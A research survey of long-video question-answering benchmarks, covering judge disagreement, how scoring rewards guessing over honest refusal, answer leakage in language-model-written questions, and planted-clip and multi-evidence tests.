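Piercy and colleagues' two judges, which disagreed about Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers on LVBench, also disagree on other benchmarks. On EgoSchema, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 22.6% of the answers correct and GPT-5.4 mini marked 30.2% correct. On NExT-QA, Claude marked more correct, 63.2% to 54.0%. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so adding a constant can't convert one judge's scores into the other's. On EgoSchema, the choice of judge also determines whether Gemini or Deep Video Discovery ranks first. When the researchers had the judges mark the same answers three times, the scores typically varied by a few hundredths of a point, so the disagreement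 comes from how each judge evaluates the answers.

Answers to questions about long videos are harder to mark. *CG-Bench* (2024) points out that such questions tend to be ambiguous, because the same description may fit several scenes, and that a correct answer can take many forms. It has GPT-4o first decide whether it can mark the answer from the text alone, and if it can't, also gives it images from the video. *LongVQUBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faults in picture quality, uses GPT-5 as its judge and still lists varied phrasing and partial answers as a limitation.

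VideoEval-Pro mostly avoids the problem by using very short reference answers, such as "yellow" or "three", which leave a judge little room for interpretation. But such answers can test only facts. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) asks what characters in full-length films think and feel, and its reference answers average 61 words. Its graders check each answer claim by claim, both for recall (how much of the reference answer it contains) and for precision (how much of what it states is right). A model can't gain by writing down everything that might be true, because the wrong claims lower its precision. The method still needs a reliable judge, but each decision covers only one claim.

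Free-text questions are harder, and a harder test can be a fairer one, but the extra difficulty is a problem when it has nothing to do with the video, as with LVBench's unfinished sentence about the drummers. So an open-ended score of 44% doesn't mean that a model understands 44% of what it is shown. Comparisons between models, or between 32 frames and 512, are safer as long as the questions, the judge and its instructions stay the same.

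### What scoring does to honesty

Standard multiple-choice scoring rewards a model for guessing when it can't work out the answer. A model that can answer 60% of the questions on LVBench scores 70% on average if it guesses the rest, and 60% if it responds that it didn't see the relevant scenes. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, because the expected score from a guess among four options would then be 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.

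Group scoring doesn't remove the incentive to guess. In a consistency group, a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal, and a lucky guess on the fourth question after three correct answers adds 44 points out of 100, compared with 25 if each question counted equally.

Free-text scoring can also reward guessing if the marking rules discourage doubt. VideoEval-Pro instructs GPT-4o to mark an answer incorrect if it contains expressions such as "possibly" or "I think". A refusal counts as "not attempted", but only correct answers earn points. A correct guess stated confidently therefore scores a point, while the same answer given cautiously doesn't.

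#### VirtueBench: an answer key for each number of frames

If 64 frames miss the scene in question, a model should say that the frames don't show it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *VirtueBench* to test this, with a separate answer key for each frame count. They took questions from six benchmarks, including Video-MME and LVBench, converted them to free text and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from one frame or general knowledge. They then sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 frames to 1,024. For each set of frames, annotators wrote down the answer it supports, or that it doesn't provide enough information.

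One question asks how many points a basketball team had when its opponents first scored. A 64-frame sample of the video skips that moment, so the correct response is to decline to answer. With 512 frames, the correct answer is seven. Given 64 frames, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined, while Qwen3-VL-8B answered three.

The benchmark has 1,328 questions. The published percentages imply that 510 of them, or 38%, are unanswerable with 64 frames, compared with 87 of 587 with 1,024 frames. The models' instructions told them not to guess. These are the results with 64 frames:

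| Model | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, declined | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 71.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1% | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 61.7% | 19.8% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 38.4% |

The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that always declines to answer. It would beat LLaVA-Video, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell which questions are answerable. Of the real models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B declines most often when it should, but it gets fewer of the answerable questions right than LLaVA-Video does, presumably because it declines many of those too. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best balance.

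When Yu and colleagues removed the instruction not to guess, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been able to decline. Ordinary benchmark prompts and most people's questions don't include such an instruction.

Overall scores on VirtueBench tend to fall as the number of frames rises, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of processing long inputs. However, the questions differ between frame counts, since only the longer videos can supply 1,024 frames. From 64 frames to 1,024, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on answerable questions stays at about 59%, but its refusal rate on unanswerable ones drops from 58% to 23%, perhaps because a model given more frames is more likely to find something that looks like the answer.

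#### ClueProbe: when a guess is the right answer

Evidence can also be partial. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, published ClueProbe in November 2026, with newer models than VirtueBench. Its 1,721 questions concern silent clips of 3 to 60 seconds, so it isn't a long-video benchmark, but a model that samples an hour of footage is often in the same position. Annotators sorted the questions into three kinds:

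- *Answerable*: the clip shows the answer.
- *Guessable*: the clip doesn't show the answer but narrows it down. A worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next.
- *Unanswerable*: nothing in the clip bears on the question.

The right response to a guessable question is a guess labelled as one, for example with "probably". Each model answered the questions under two prompts. The plain prompt just asks for a brief answer, and the other explicitly allows an answer, a guess or a refusal.

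| Model and prompt | Answerable, correct | Guessable, correct and presented as a guess | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | 97.7% | 3.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, three choices | 92.4% | 49.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 96.7% | 2.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three choices | 95.7% | 24.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 88.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, three choices | 89.3% | 1.6% | 86.8% |

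The models do use the clues. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer the clues support on 85.5% of the guessable questions, but nearly always stated it as a fact. The second prompt made all three models decline more often, and sometimes too often, with Qwen3-VL-8B refusing 51% of the guessable questions.

GPT-6.1 Terra also declined only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions when given the plain prompt and no video, far fewer than when it had the clip. Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version declined 42.6%. Refusals may therefore lower one model's blind score and hardly affect another's, which makes blind scores harder to compare across models.

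Zhang, Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways on the same data, changing only the target response for guessable questions. The model trained to refuse these questions refused 92% of them, along with 16% of answerable ones. The model trained to give a hedged guess did so appropriately on 40.4% of guessable questions under the second prompt, up from 1.6% before training. It refused 2.1% of answerable questions, slightly fewer than before training.

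## Questions written by language models: EgoSchema, HourVideo, HLV-1K and ALLVB

Annotators wrote the questions in LVBench and Video-MME by hand, after watching every video in full. This takes an hour or more for a long video, and since 2023 many builders have used language models to write some or all of the questions. The models usually work from text about the footage, such as narrations, captions or a film script. The resulting benchmarks differ widely in how easily their questions can be answered without the video. In Song and colleagues' 2026 tests, the best score without any video was 73% on ALLVB and 23% on HourVideo, while guessing would score 20% on either.

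### EgoSchema: from narrations to questions

Mangalam and colleagues built EgoSchema from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,670 hours of everyday life filmed with body-worn cameras. Narrators had paused the Ego4D footage again and again to describe everything the camera wearer, called C, was doing. This left 3.85 million short sentences, each with a time. The team turned them into questions in four stages:

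1. *Clips.* They took three-minute clips that didn't overlap and kept those with at least 30 narrations.
2. *Writing.* A language model read a clip's narrations and wrote three questions. In a second request, it wrote one correct answer and four wrong ones for each.
3. *Automatic filters.* Software removed badly formatted output and questions that contained stray words from the instructions, such as "timestamp". A language model then guessed at each remaining question without the narrations, and the team deleted those it got right.
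4. *Human review.* Reviewers kept a question only if it was well formed, its marked answer was right, its four distractors were wrong and its temporal certificate was at least 30 seconds. A second round repeated the check.

The language models never saw the video. Only the reviewers did.

The team settled on two requests by trial and error. A single request for everything cost the least, but the three questions were nearly alike, many answers marked correct were wrong, and many distractors were right. Using one request per question gave better answers, but the questions were still repetitive because the model wrote each one without seeing the others. Writing the three questions together fixed the repetition. Moving the distractors to a third request cost more and gave worse correct answers than writing both together. The team tried about 85 prompts, and only GPT-4, Bard and Claude wrote good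 questions often enough. Weaker models tended to write distractors that were obviously wrong or so close to the answer that they were also right.

Most of the work was still human review. Reviewers rejected 75% to 80% of the drafts in the first round, and over 97% of the rest passed the second. The final set has just over 5,000 questions, so reviewers must have read at least 20,000 drafts. It covers over 250 hours of video, with about one question per clip.

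### Why three minutes counted as long

Mangalam and colleagues call EgoSchema's clips "very long-form" because of their temporal certificate, the footage a person must see to be sure of the answer. They call a task short if its certificate is around one second, long-form at around ten seconds and very long-form at around a hundred. On 100 randomly chosen EgoSchema questions, the median was about 100 seconds, which is more than half the clip and 5.7 times as long as in the next-highest dataset they measured. About six in ten LVBench questions have a marked clue under 30 seconds, so a typical EgoSchema question needs more footage than a typical LVBench question, although LVBench's videos are over twenty times as long.

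That median is high partly because reviewers threw out every question with a certificate under 30 seconds, and the style of the questions probably accounts for the rest. One question is about the "overarching behavior" of C and a man, and the correct answer is that the man is showing C a card game while C takes notes. A person has to watch most of the clip to be certain that this describes the whole of it, but a glimpse of the cards may be enough to choose it over the four other descriptions.

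Models do seem to rely on glimpses of the video, as *Neptune*'s average of 1.6 frames per EgoSchema question suggested. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, 32 frames from the whole clip, and it scored 78%. It scored 70% with 16 frames from the first half only, and 74% with 16 from the second half only. Each half lasts 90 seconds, less than the median certificate.

### People and models on EgoSchema

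| Who answered | What they received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | n/a | 20.0% |
| VIOLET (2022) | 75 frames | 19.6% |
| FrozenBiLM (2022) | 90 frames | 26.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl (2023) | 5 frames | 31.1% |
| InternVideo (2022) | 90 frames | 32.1% |
| People | Video, under one minute to answer | 67.0% |
| People | One frame per second | 67.2% |
| People | Video first, then the question | 76.2% |
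| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 32 frames | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 32 frames | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Question and options only | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Question and options only | 56.7% |

In 2023, the gap between people and models was more than 40 points. The early models also made poor use of extra frames. InternVideo's accuracy rose 0.7 points when the number of frames increased from 10 to 90, and mPLUG-Owl's fell from 31.1% with five frames to chance level with 30.

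Mangalam and colleagues found it curious that people scored slightly higher when they watched the video before reading the question (76.2%) than when they had no restrictions (75.0%). The difference is too small to mean anything, because most of the human scores come from five hours of video, or about 100 questions, and so are uncertain by eight or nine points either way.

The models of 2026 score slightly above the human figure, but this is weak evidence that they follow the clips better than people do, because people agreed with the answer key on only three questions in four. A small model such as Qwen3-VL-8B scores about as well as Claude, as one would expect if most of the questions that models still miss are ambiguous or wrong. Judges in *Video-Index* attributed about a fifth of Gemini's 45 errors to faults in the data or the test set-up.

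The larger problem is that models can guess many of the answers without the video. The filter in stage 3 should have removed most such questions, but it removed only those that one language model from 2023 guessed correctly. Without video, Gemini 3.5 Flash now gets 39% of the remaining questions right and Claude gets 57%. Claude does just as well when it sees only the five options, without the question.

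Mangalam and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023. They gave a language model the narrations and the options but not the question, and it scored about 20%. They took this as proof that the distractors were plausible and dropped the test from their pipeline. Three years later, a model with neither the narrations nor the question scores 57%. Better models explain some of the change, and the human review may explain some too. Reviewers had to confirm that every distractor was wrong, which is easier when the mistake is crude, so the review may have favoured questions with crude distractors. Nobody has checked this, but comparing the options of accepted and rejected drafts would be a simple way to do so.

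### HourVideo: experts rewrite the drafts

HourVideo (2024) also uses Ego4D but asks about whole recordings, from 20 minutes to two hours long. It has 12,976 questions with five options each, about 500 videos. The questions fall into four groups:

- *Summarisation* covers the main events of a recording.
- *Perception* covers recalling facts and keeping track of things that appear repeatedly.
- *Visual reasoning* covers where things are, how long they take, why they happen, what will happen next and what would have happened otherwise.
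- *Navigation* covers how to get from one room to another, or where to find an object.

Language models drafted questions from the narrations and revised them after human feedback. A blind filter removed questions that language models could answer without the video. Experts then corrected and rewrote the remaining questions, whereas EgoSchema's reviewers could only accept or reject drafts.

Human experts scored 85.0% on HourVideo. *VAMBA* (Ren, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an efficient model for hour-long video, compares several models on the benchmark. The highest score there is 37.3%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B scored 33.8%, and GPT-4o scored 19.6%, about what guessing would. These models are now old, but newer ones score even lower, for reasons that may have little to do with the models.

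### HLV-1K and ALLVB: captions and film plots

HLV-1K (2025) has 14,847 questions about 1,009 videos of roughly an hour. A language model wrote them from automatically generated captions of the footage. ALLVB (2025) is the largest of the four, with about 252,000 questions on 1,376 videos that average nearly two hours. GPT-4o wrote the questions from film scripts and plot commentary, and people only checked the quality.

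A script is a convenient source because it already contains the names, motives and order of events that would take an annotator two hours to collect. But it records the plot rather than what a viewer can see in any given frame. Reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias also describe the plots of well-known films, so a language model may have learned the answers from them before the test.

### The same tests on all of them

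Song and colleagues ran their shortcut tests on these four benchmarks and on LVBench and Video-MME, which have human-written questions. The last two columns show results for Claude Opus 5, one with 32 frames as input and the other with a description of the whole video instead of frames. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the description without access to the question.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Question and options | 32 frames | Written description |
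|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20% | 57% | 57% | 78% | 80% |
| HourVideo | 20% | 23% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| HLV-1K | 25% | 58% | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| ALLVB | 20% | 60% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| LVBench | 25% | 33% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| Video-MME | 25% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 71% |

Giving the model 32 frames adds almost nothing to its score on HourVideo, HLV-1K or ALLVB. With or without the frames, it does badly on HourVideo and well on the other two. When given the frames, the model still correctly answered about five in six of the HLV-1K questions it had got right without them. On HourVideo it did so for only about a third, as if it were guessing afresh.

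#### Distractors

Models that answer without the video can get most of their above-chance score from the answer options alone, so who writes the distractors matters more than who writes the question. On ALLVB, the best blind score is 53 points above chance, and a model that sees only the options scores 40 points above chance. On HLV-1K, the corresponding figures are 42 and 33.

But machine writing can't be the whole explanation, because a model also gains 21 points from the options that Video-MME's human annotators wrote. A model gains only eight from the options in LVBench, whose annotators were told to match the right and wrong options in length, form and format. Careful rules for the options seem to help more than having a person write them.

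#### Text in, text out

The last column shows a different weakness in EgoSchema. Its questions come from a written account of the clip, and Claude answers them at least as well from another written account as from the frames. On LVBench and Video-MME, where people wrote the questions while looking at the footage, replacing the frames with a description lowers Claude's score by 12 and 9 points respectively. The difference makes sense because a language model working from narrations can only ask about what somebody has described, and nobody may have mentioned details such as the colour of a mug in the background.

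The comparison covers only a few benchmarks, and EgoSchema's clips are also much shorter, so one paragraph can describe more of what happens in them. HLV-1K and ALLVB don't resolve this, because a model hardly needs the description on those benchmarks either.

#### Plot knowledge

ALLVB is the obvious benchmark for testing whether models answer from what they already know of a film's plot. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the same score when all 32 frames came from a single tenth of the film as when they covered the whole film, and Claude's score rose only from 73% to 76% when it was given 600 frames instead of 32. The footage therefore provides very little of the information these models use to answer.

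The models may remember the films, but this is hard to show because they score high from the options alone. Options that name the characters may identify the film, in which case memory could explain the 40 points. Differences in tone or detail between the options could produce the same 40 points even for an unknown film. To help separate these explanations, researchers could replace the names with neutral ones ("the older brother") or test only films released after the model's training data ends. If the blind score stayed high in both experiments, the distractors would be the cause.

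HLV-1K probably depends less on this kind of memory. Claude's score rose to 79% with 512 frames, 12 points above the best blind score, so some of the questions do need the video, perhaps one in eight.

Song and colleagues also measured how familiar each benchmark's wording is to a language model, which is a rough sign of whether the text was in its training data. Lower numbers mean more familiar text. EgoSchema, HLV-1K, ALLVB and HourVideo all fall between 6.7 and 7.0, and LVBench is at 8.3. Text written by one model may be familiar to another even if it wasn't in the training data. HourVideo's wording is nearly as familiar as ALLVB's, but its questions reveal almost nothing about the answers, so familiar wording can't be what makes ALLVB easy.

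#### Human rewriting

HourVideo is the only one of the four whose experts rewrote the questions, and the only one whose options leak almost nothing about the answers. The rewriting may not be the reason, because models also score at chance when they see the video, and a flawed benchmark can do perfectly in a blind test. If HourVideo's answer key were shuffled at random, models would score 20% whether they were given the options, the question or the video. Song and colleagues' results look much like that.

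### What a score near chance means

A low score on HourVideo has at least three possible explanations: the model can't answer the questions, the frames don't contain the evidence, or the questions, answer key or test are flawed.

With 32 frames, a model could easily miss the evidence it needs. In an hour of footage, the frames are nearly two minutes apart, and a question about where C put the scissors could depend on a moment in between. But Claude scored 23% with 600 frames, or one every six seconds, while LVBench scores rose by 18 points over the same range. Some of HourVideo's tasks may need even denser frames, since it is difficult to follow somebody from room to room in snapshots six seconds apart. Summarisation seems less likely to need them.

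The kind of mistake also doesn't show whether a model never received the right frame or received it and overlooked it. Judges attributed 63% of the HourVideo errors they could classify to answers that sounded likely but didn't come from the video, and a model can give such answers in either case.

The third explanation deserves more attention because of older scores on HourVideo. Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024, scored 33.8% in Ren and colleagues' comparison, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 20% with 32 frames and 21% with 128 in Song and colleagues' test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, beat Claude Opus 5 by about 14 points even when Claude had 600 frames. Models have improved greatly on nearly every other video benchmark since then, so the difference most likely comes from how the two groups ran the test. They may have used different questions, prompts or versions of the videos. The older scores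 are well above chance, so HourVideo's answer key can't be badly scrambled, but a mismatch between questions and videos in the newer test would go unnoticed.

Finding out would require running one model under both set-ups on the same questions. Until then, the 24% in the table is poor evidence about both HourVideo and Claude. The human score of 85.0% at least shows that people can answer most of the questions.

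### Are machine-written questions worth it?

The argument for having language models write the questions is that it costs less. LVBench's annotators earned about $1.10 per question, including pay for the time they spent watching the videos. At that rate, ALLVB's 252,000 questions would have cost about $277,000. HourVideo, which also used experts to rewrite questions, has about a twentieth as many as ALLVB.

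ALLVB has so many questions that, if they were independent, chance would move a model's score by only about 0.2 points. That precision is of little use when a model can score 53 points above guessing without watching the videos. A few thousand sound questions give a margin of error under two points, which is enough for nearly every comparison between models.

A large benchmark can still be useful as raw material even if models can answer many of its questions without the video. Deleting every ALLVB question that the best blind model answers correctly (73% of them) would leave about 68,000, far more than LVBench, Video-MME and EgoSchema have together. Mislabelled questions would be concentrated among the remaining ones, as in *Video-Index*, so people would need to check a sample of a few thousand. A stronger blind model would later answer some of these questions from clues that this one missed,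 as happened with EgoSchema.

ALLVB supplied 45 of the 840 hardest questions that Song and colleagues picked, the third most of any source. HLV-1K supplied seven, HourVideo two and EgoSchema one.

Newer projects check drafted questions more thoroughly before people review them. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI glasses built from 52.9 hours of first-person recordings and their transcripts. Gemini 3 Flash described the footage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions. In a separate step, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each draft against the descriptions for accuracy, causality and natural phrasing, and sent weak ones back for revision. People then reviewed the questions that passed. The final set has 4,853 questions, about 92 per hour of footage, compared with 13 per hour in LVBench.

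The options for each question also follow a pattern, with one correct answer, one vague answer, one wrong answer and one saying that the question can't be answered. The vague answer is true but incomplete, so a model can't rule it out as implausible. But a model might learn to exploit the pattern by choosing the more specific of two similar options.

The evidence here is mixed on whether a model has an advantage on a test it helped to write. Gemini 3 Flash, which described the footage and revised the drafts, got the top score of 61.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions, scored 53.2%, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.3%. When Alam and colleagues switched to a different search system, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.6% and fell behind GPT-5.4 at 48.0%.

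## Finding one moment or combining several: LongVideoBench, MLVU, TimeScope and HERBench

LVBench's clue durations record where the evidence for a question lies, but its annotators could ask about any number of moments. Several other benchmarks fix that number in advance, and some insert the moments into the video. Researchers can then give a model exactly the right frames, or move the evidence, and measure how the score changes.

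### LongVideoBench: point to a moment, then ask about it

*LongVideoBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,763 web videos and 6,678 questions. Each question describes a moment in the video and then asks about it. About half are "perception" questions about a single moment. The rest are "relation" questions, which require a model to connect several moments, for example by putting them in order or following an object from one scene to another.

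LongVideoBench's videos run from eight seconds to an hour and average just under eight minutes. About a quarter last 15 minutes or more, but annotators wrote three questions for each of these and one for each clip under a minute, so the longest videos supply about 43% of the questions. Some papers report scores only on those questions. *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding with Audiovisual Entity Cohesion and Agentic Search* (2026), for example, uses 564 of the 1,337 questions with public answers. Wu and colleagues keep the answers to the other 5,341 questions hidden, which makes it harder for a company to train on them by accident.

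The project page, *LongVideoBench* (2024), gives an example of a relation question. Near the start of a video, a woman in a red top carries a black backpack. About three minutes later, she comes down a hill with tall rocks. The question is how her backpack has changed, and the options include a dark red jacket hanging on it, a white jacket hanging on it and no change. In principle, a model has to do three things:

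1. Find the opening scene and note what the backpack looks like.
2. Find the scene on the hill and look at the backpack again.
3. Compare the two.

The second step alone may be enough to answer correctly. The question already describes the opening scene, and the options describe the backpack on the hill. A model that sees a white jacket hanging there can pick that option without looking at the beginning. The question also states both times (0:19 and 3:34), so a search agent would not need to find either moment.

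#### What the subtitles add

Every video has subtitles, and the software places each piece of text between the two frames closest to it in time. About 40% of the questions involve the subtitles. Most of these quote a spoken line to identify a moment and then ask what is on screen.

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles only | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| Frames only | 60.6% | 62.9% | 56.0% |
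| Both | 66.7% | 63.9% | 59.0% |

Subtitles add one to six points to the score from frames alone, which is surprisingly little if two in five questions depend on them. A model that can't tell when somebody spoke a line should have trouble with a question about that moment. Perhaps it can often answer anyway because only one option fits the general look of the video.

The 45% from subtitles alone is also hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues didn't test the models on the questions without frames or subtitles. Chance is about 21%, but a 2026 model gets 53% from the wording of the questions alone in the blind test by Song and colleagues, so the wording could account for the whole 45%.

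GPT-4o averages about 71% on the perception categories and 63% on the relation categories. It scores lowest by far, 44.3%, on putting several scenes in order. The wrong options in that category are the same scenes in other orders, so no option stands out by its content. Some of the drop may therefore come from more plausible wrong options rather than harder reasoning.

### MLVU: the whole video, one detail or several

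*MLVU* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 3,102 questions by how much of the video an answer needs. The videos last from three minutes to over two hours and average about 15 minutes.

- *Holistic* tasks (851 questions) concern the whole video, such as its topic, a summary or the kind of crime in a piece of surveillance footage.
- *Single-detail* tasks (1,656 questions) concern one scene.
- *Multi-detail* tasks (595 questions) ask a model to order several actions or count repetitions of one.

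The test set has six options per question, so chance is 16.7%. These are averages over the multiple-choice tasks in each group:

| Model | Whole video | One detail | Several details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one frame every two seconds | 76.3% | 49.3% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 32 frames | 70.0% | 54.4% | 29.5% |
| InternVL-2, 16 frames | 68.5% | 49.2% | 24.0% |
| Video-XL, 256 frames | 53.1% | 45.8% | 40.2% |

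The questions about the whole video are the easiest, as on LVBench, where models do best on questions with the longest clues. A few frames are usually enough to show, for example, that a video is a cooking tutorial.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have trouble handling several details at once, noting that accuracy falls as the number of actions to count rises. But sparse frame sampling could produce the same result. In a 15-minute video, InternVL-2's 16 frames are nearly a minute apart and miss most of the short clips it is supposed to count. It scores 15.0% on the counting task, no better than guessing, while Video-XL, with 256 frames, scores 31.7%. Judging by the percentages, the task seems to have only about 60 test questions, so gaps of a few points are not meaningful.

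### Planted clips

For three of its tasks, which make up about a third of its questions, MLVU inserts short clips from other datasets into a long background video at random points. In the single-detail task, the clip is stock footage or a computer animation, and the question describes it in enough detail that it can't refer to any other clip. The ordering task uses clips of several different actions. The counting task uses several clips of one action, inserted after a manual check that the background video doesn't already contain that action.

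Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) is built entirely this way, with clips of 5 to 10 seconds in videos of one minute to eight hours. It has three tasks:

- A question about one planted clip, such as what mode of transport it shows. One good frame is enough.
- Two to four clips that each display a "secret word", which the model has to report in order.
- A question about movement within a clip, such as how many times a man swings his axe.

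Apollo LMMs, the group that publishes the data, lists about 1,500 questions for TimeScope and 450 for a companion set, LongTimeScope.

When researchers plant a clip in a video, they know exactly where the evidence is, and a model can't know the answer from having read about the film. They can also put the same clip into a ten-minute video and a ten-hour one, so any difference in the score comes from the length. When Hugging Face first ran TimeScope, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that stayed accurate on videos over an hour.

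A correct answer shows that the model received at least one frame of the clip and picked it out from the rest. Receiving the frame is a large part of the difficulty. At one frame per second, an eight-hour video has 28,800 frames, or about two million tokens at Google's default setting, which is too many for a million-token window. If the model receives 600 evenly spaced frames instead, they are 48 seconds apart, and they include a frame from a five-second clip only about one time in ten. This is probably why TimeScope and LongTimeScope were the only benchmarks in Video-Index on which a small model's score still rose when it went from 512 to 1,024 frames.

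#### Why the clip may be easy to spot

Li, Chao and Li (2025), in *Two Causally Related Needles in a Video Haystack*, object that MLVU's planted material looks different from the surrounding video, which a model may use as a shortcut. For example, a stock clip of a train stands out in the middle of a lecture. In real footage, the scene a person wants usually resembles many others. Someone looking for the third corner kick of a football match has to rule out the others.

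The simplest planted tests, which insert a single image, no longer distinguish between models. *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) reports that many score over 99%. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3-VL model finds the image every time in videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours, at one frame per second. Such a model is therefore unlikely to fail on LVBench simply because it loses track of frames in a long input. The result is little evidence of whether it can tell two similar scenes apart.

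*VideoChat-Flash* proposes a harder version, in which a model has to follow a chain of images to reach the right one. *NeMo* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that a program can cut the video into short clips and check each one in turn, without ever handling a long input. This is a good way to find things, and search agents do much the same, but it means a system can score highly on a planted test without any understanding that spans the video.

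A better test would plant clips from similar footage, such as another episode of the same series, though the question would then have to be much more precise.

### HERBench: at least three pieces of evidence

Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues (2025), in *HERBench*, set out to write questions that nobody could answer from one moment. HERBench has 26,806 questions with five options each, about 336 videos that average six and a half minutes. The videos are kitchen recordings from body-worn cameras, footage of pedestrians and film trailers. Each question should need at least three separate pieces of evidence. (Some papers use a smaller set. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses HERBench Lite-v2, with 1,971 questions.)

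Software generates the questions from records of each video: the paths of the people in it, a list of its shots, or a log of actions that people have verified. The need for several pieces comes from the form of the question:

| What the question asks for | Why one moment shouldn't be enough | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| The order or duration of events | Each event has to be found and compared | 26.8% |
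| Which action, object or shot description doesn't fit | The ones that do fit have to be found | 34.8% |
| A count, or which of several people appear | Every instance has to be found | 26.3% |
| What a described person does | The clothes identify the person, and the question is about behaviour | 66.8% |

The last type is by far the weakest. To write these questions, GPT-4o describes a person's clothes from the first and last fifths of their time on screen, and their behaviour from the middle. But people rarely change clothes while on screen, so a single frame from the middle usually shows both the clothes and the behaviour. The two sets of frames also need to be only 30 frames apart, or about a second. It isn't surprising that models do much better on these questions.

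Experts checked a 15% sample of the questions and rejected 17.8% of them because fewer than three frames were enough to answer, the answer wasn't unique, or the descriptions gave something away. If the unchecked questions are similar, about 15% of the released questions break the benchmark's own rules.

#### Counting the frames a question needs

Ben-Ami and colleagues measure how much evidence a question needs with the *minimum required frame-set*. A program ranks a video's frames by how well they match the question. The measure is then

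the smallest *k*, from 1 to 16, for which a model answers correctly from the top *k* frames.

The averages leave out questions that the model answers without any frames and questions that it gets wrong even with 16. With Qwen2.5-VL as the model, HERBench averages 5.49 frames, Video-MME 5.31, LongVideoBench 4.07 and NExT-QA 2.61. LVBench isn't in the comparison.

HERBench ranks first by only a small margin, and guessing distorts the measure. The program searches for *k* by bisection instead of trying every value. It starts with about half the frames, then tries more if the model is wrong and fewer if it is right. If a model guesses afresh each time, it will usually be wrong with 8 frames, then with 12, then with 14, and an ordinary bisection will settle on about 13 on average. The question would then seem to need about 13 frames, even though the model had learned nothing from them.

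So a benchmark can get a high figure just by being hard. Ben-Ami and colleagues find that across ten benchmarks the figure rises as accuracy falls. They attribute this to models being bad at combining evidence, but guessing would produce the same pattern. The task with the highest figure, 9.05 frames, is putting four shots from a trailer in order, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scores 14.6% on it, below chance. Guessing can't fully explain the figures, though, because the model also does little better than chance at counting the people who enter part of the picture, and the figure for that task is only 3.11 frames.

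#### What happens when models get the right frames

With 16 evenly spaced frames, the 13 models score between 31.4% and 42.1%. Ben-Ami and colleagues then gave three of the models the frames that contain the evidence, along with a few other frames.

| | Evenly spaced frames | Frames with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.7% | 47.8% |
| Ovis-2.5-9B | 43.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.7% | 41.0% |
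| People | 88.8% (whole video) | 95.7% |

This is the best evidence in any of these benchmarks that models struggle to combine visual information. People answer nearly every question from the selected frames, so the frames contain what is needed, but the models still get more than half of the questions wrong.

The models' small gain is misleading, however. Ben-Ami and colleagues supplied the evidence frames only for tasks where the evidence is scarce or brief, and they name three of the twelve tasks. If those were the only three, an average gain of five points across all twelve would mean an average of about 20 points on those three. Finding the right frames would then matter a great deal, even though it isn't enough.

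They also removed the evidence frames one at a time to measure each one's influence on the answer. When a model was right, its most important frame had about half of the total influence. When it was wrong, one frame often had about 80%. Relying too much on one frame may cause the wrong answers, but a model may also rely on one frame because it doesn't understand the question.

### Causal2Needles: two clips joined by a vague word

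Li, Chao and Li's benchmark, Causal2Needles, takes a more ingenious approach. It has 4,100 questions about 192 narrated film summaries, and 1,494 of them need two clips. A language model finds a cause and its effect in the narration, at least three events apart, and then writes a question as follows:

1. It identifies something that links the two events. In the example, Superman dies in a fight, and Metropolis later holds a memorial service. The link is Superman's death.
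2. It replaces the link with a vague word, here "tragedy".
3. It asks what tragedy the memorial service commemorated and how that tragedy came about.

Because the wording is vague, a model should have to find the memorial service and learn what the tragedy was before looking for the cause, whereas a question about how Superman died would lead it straight to the fight.

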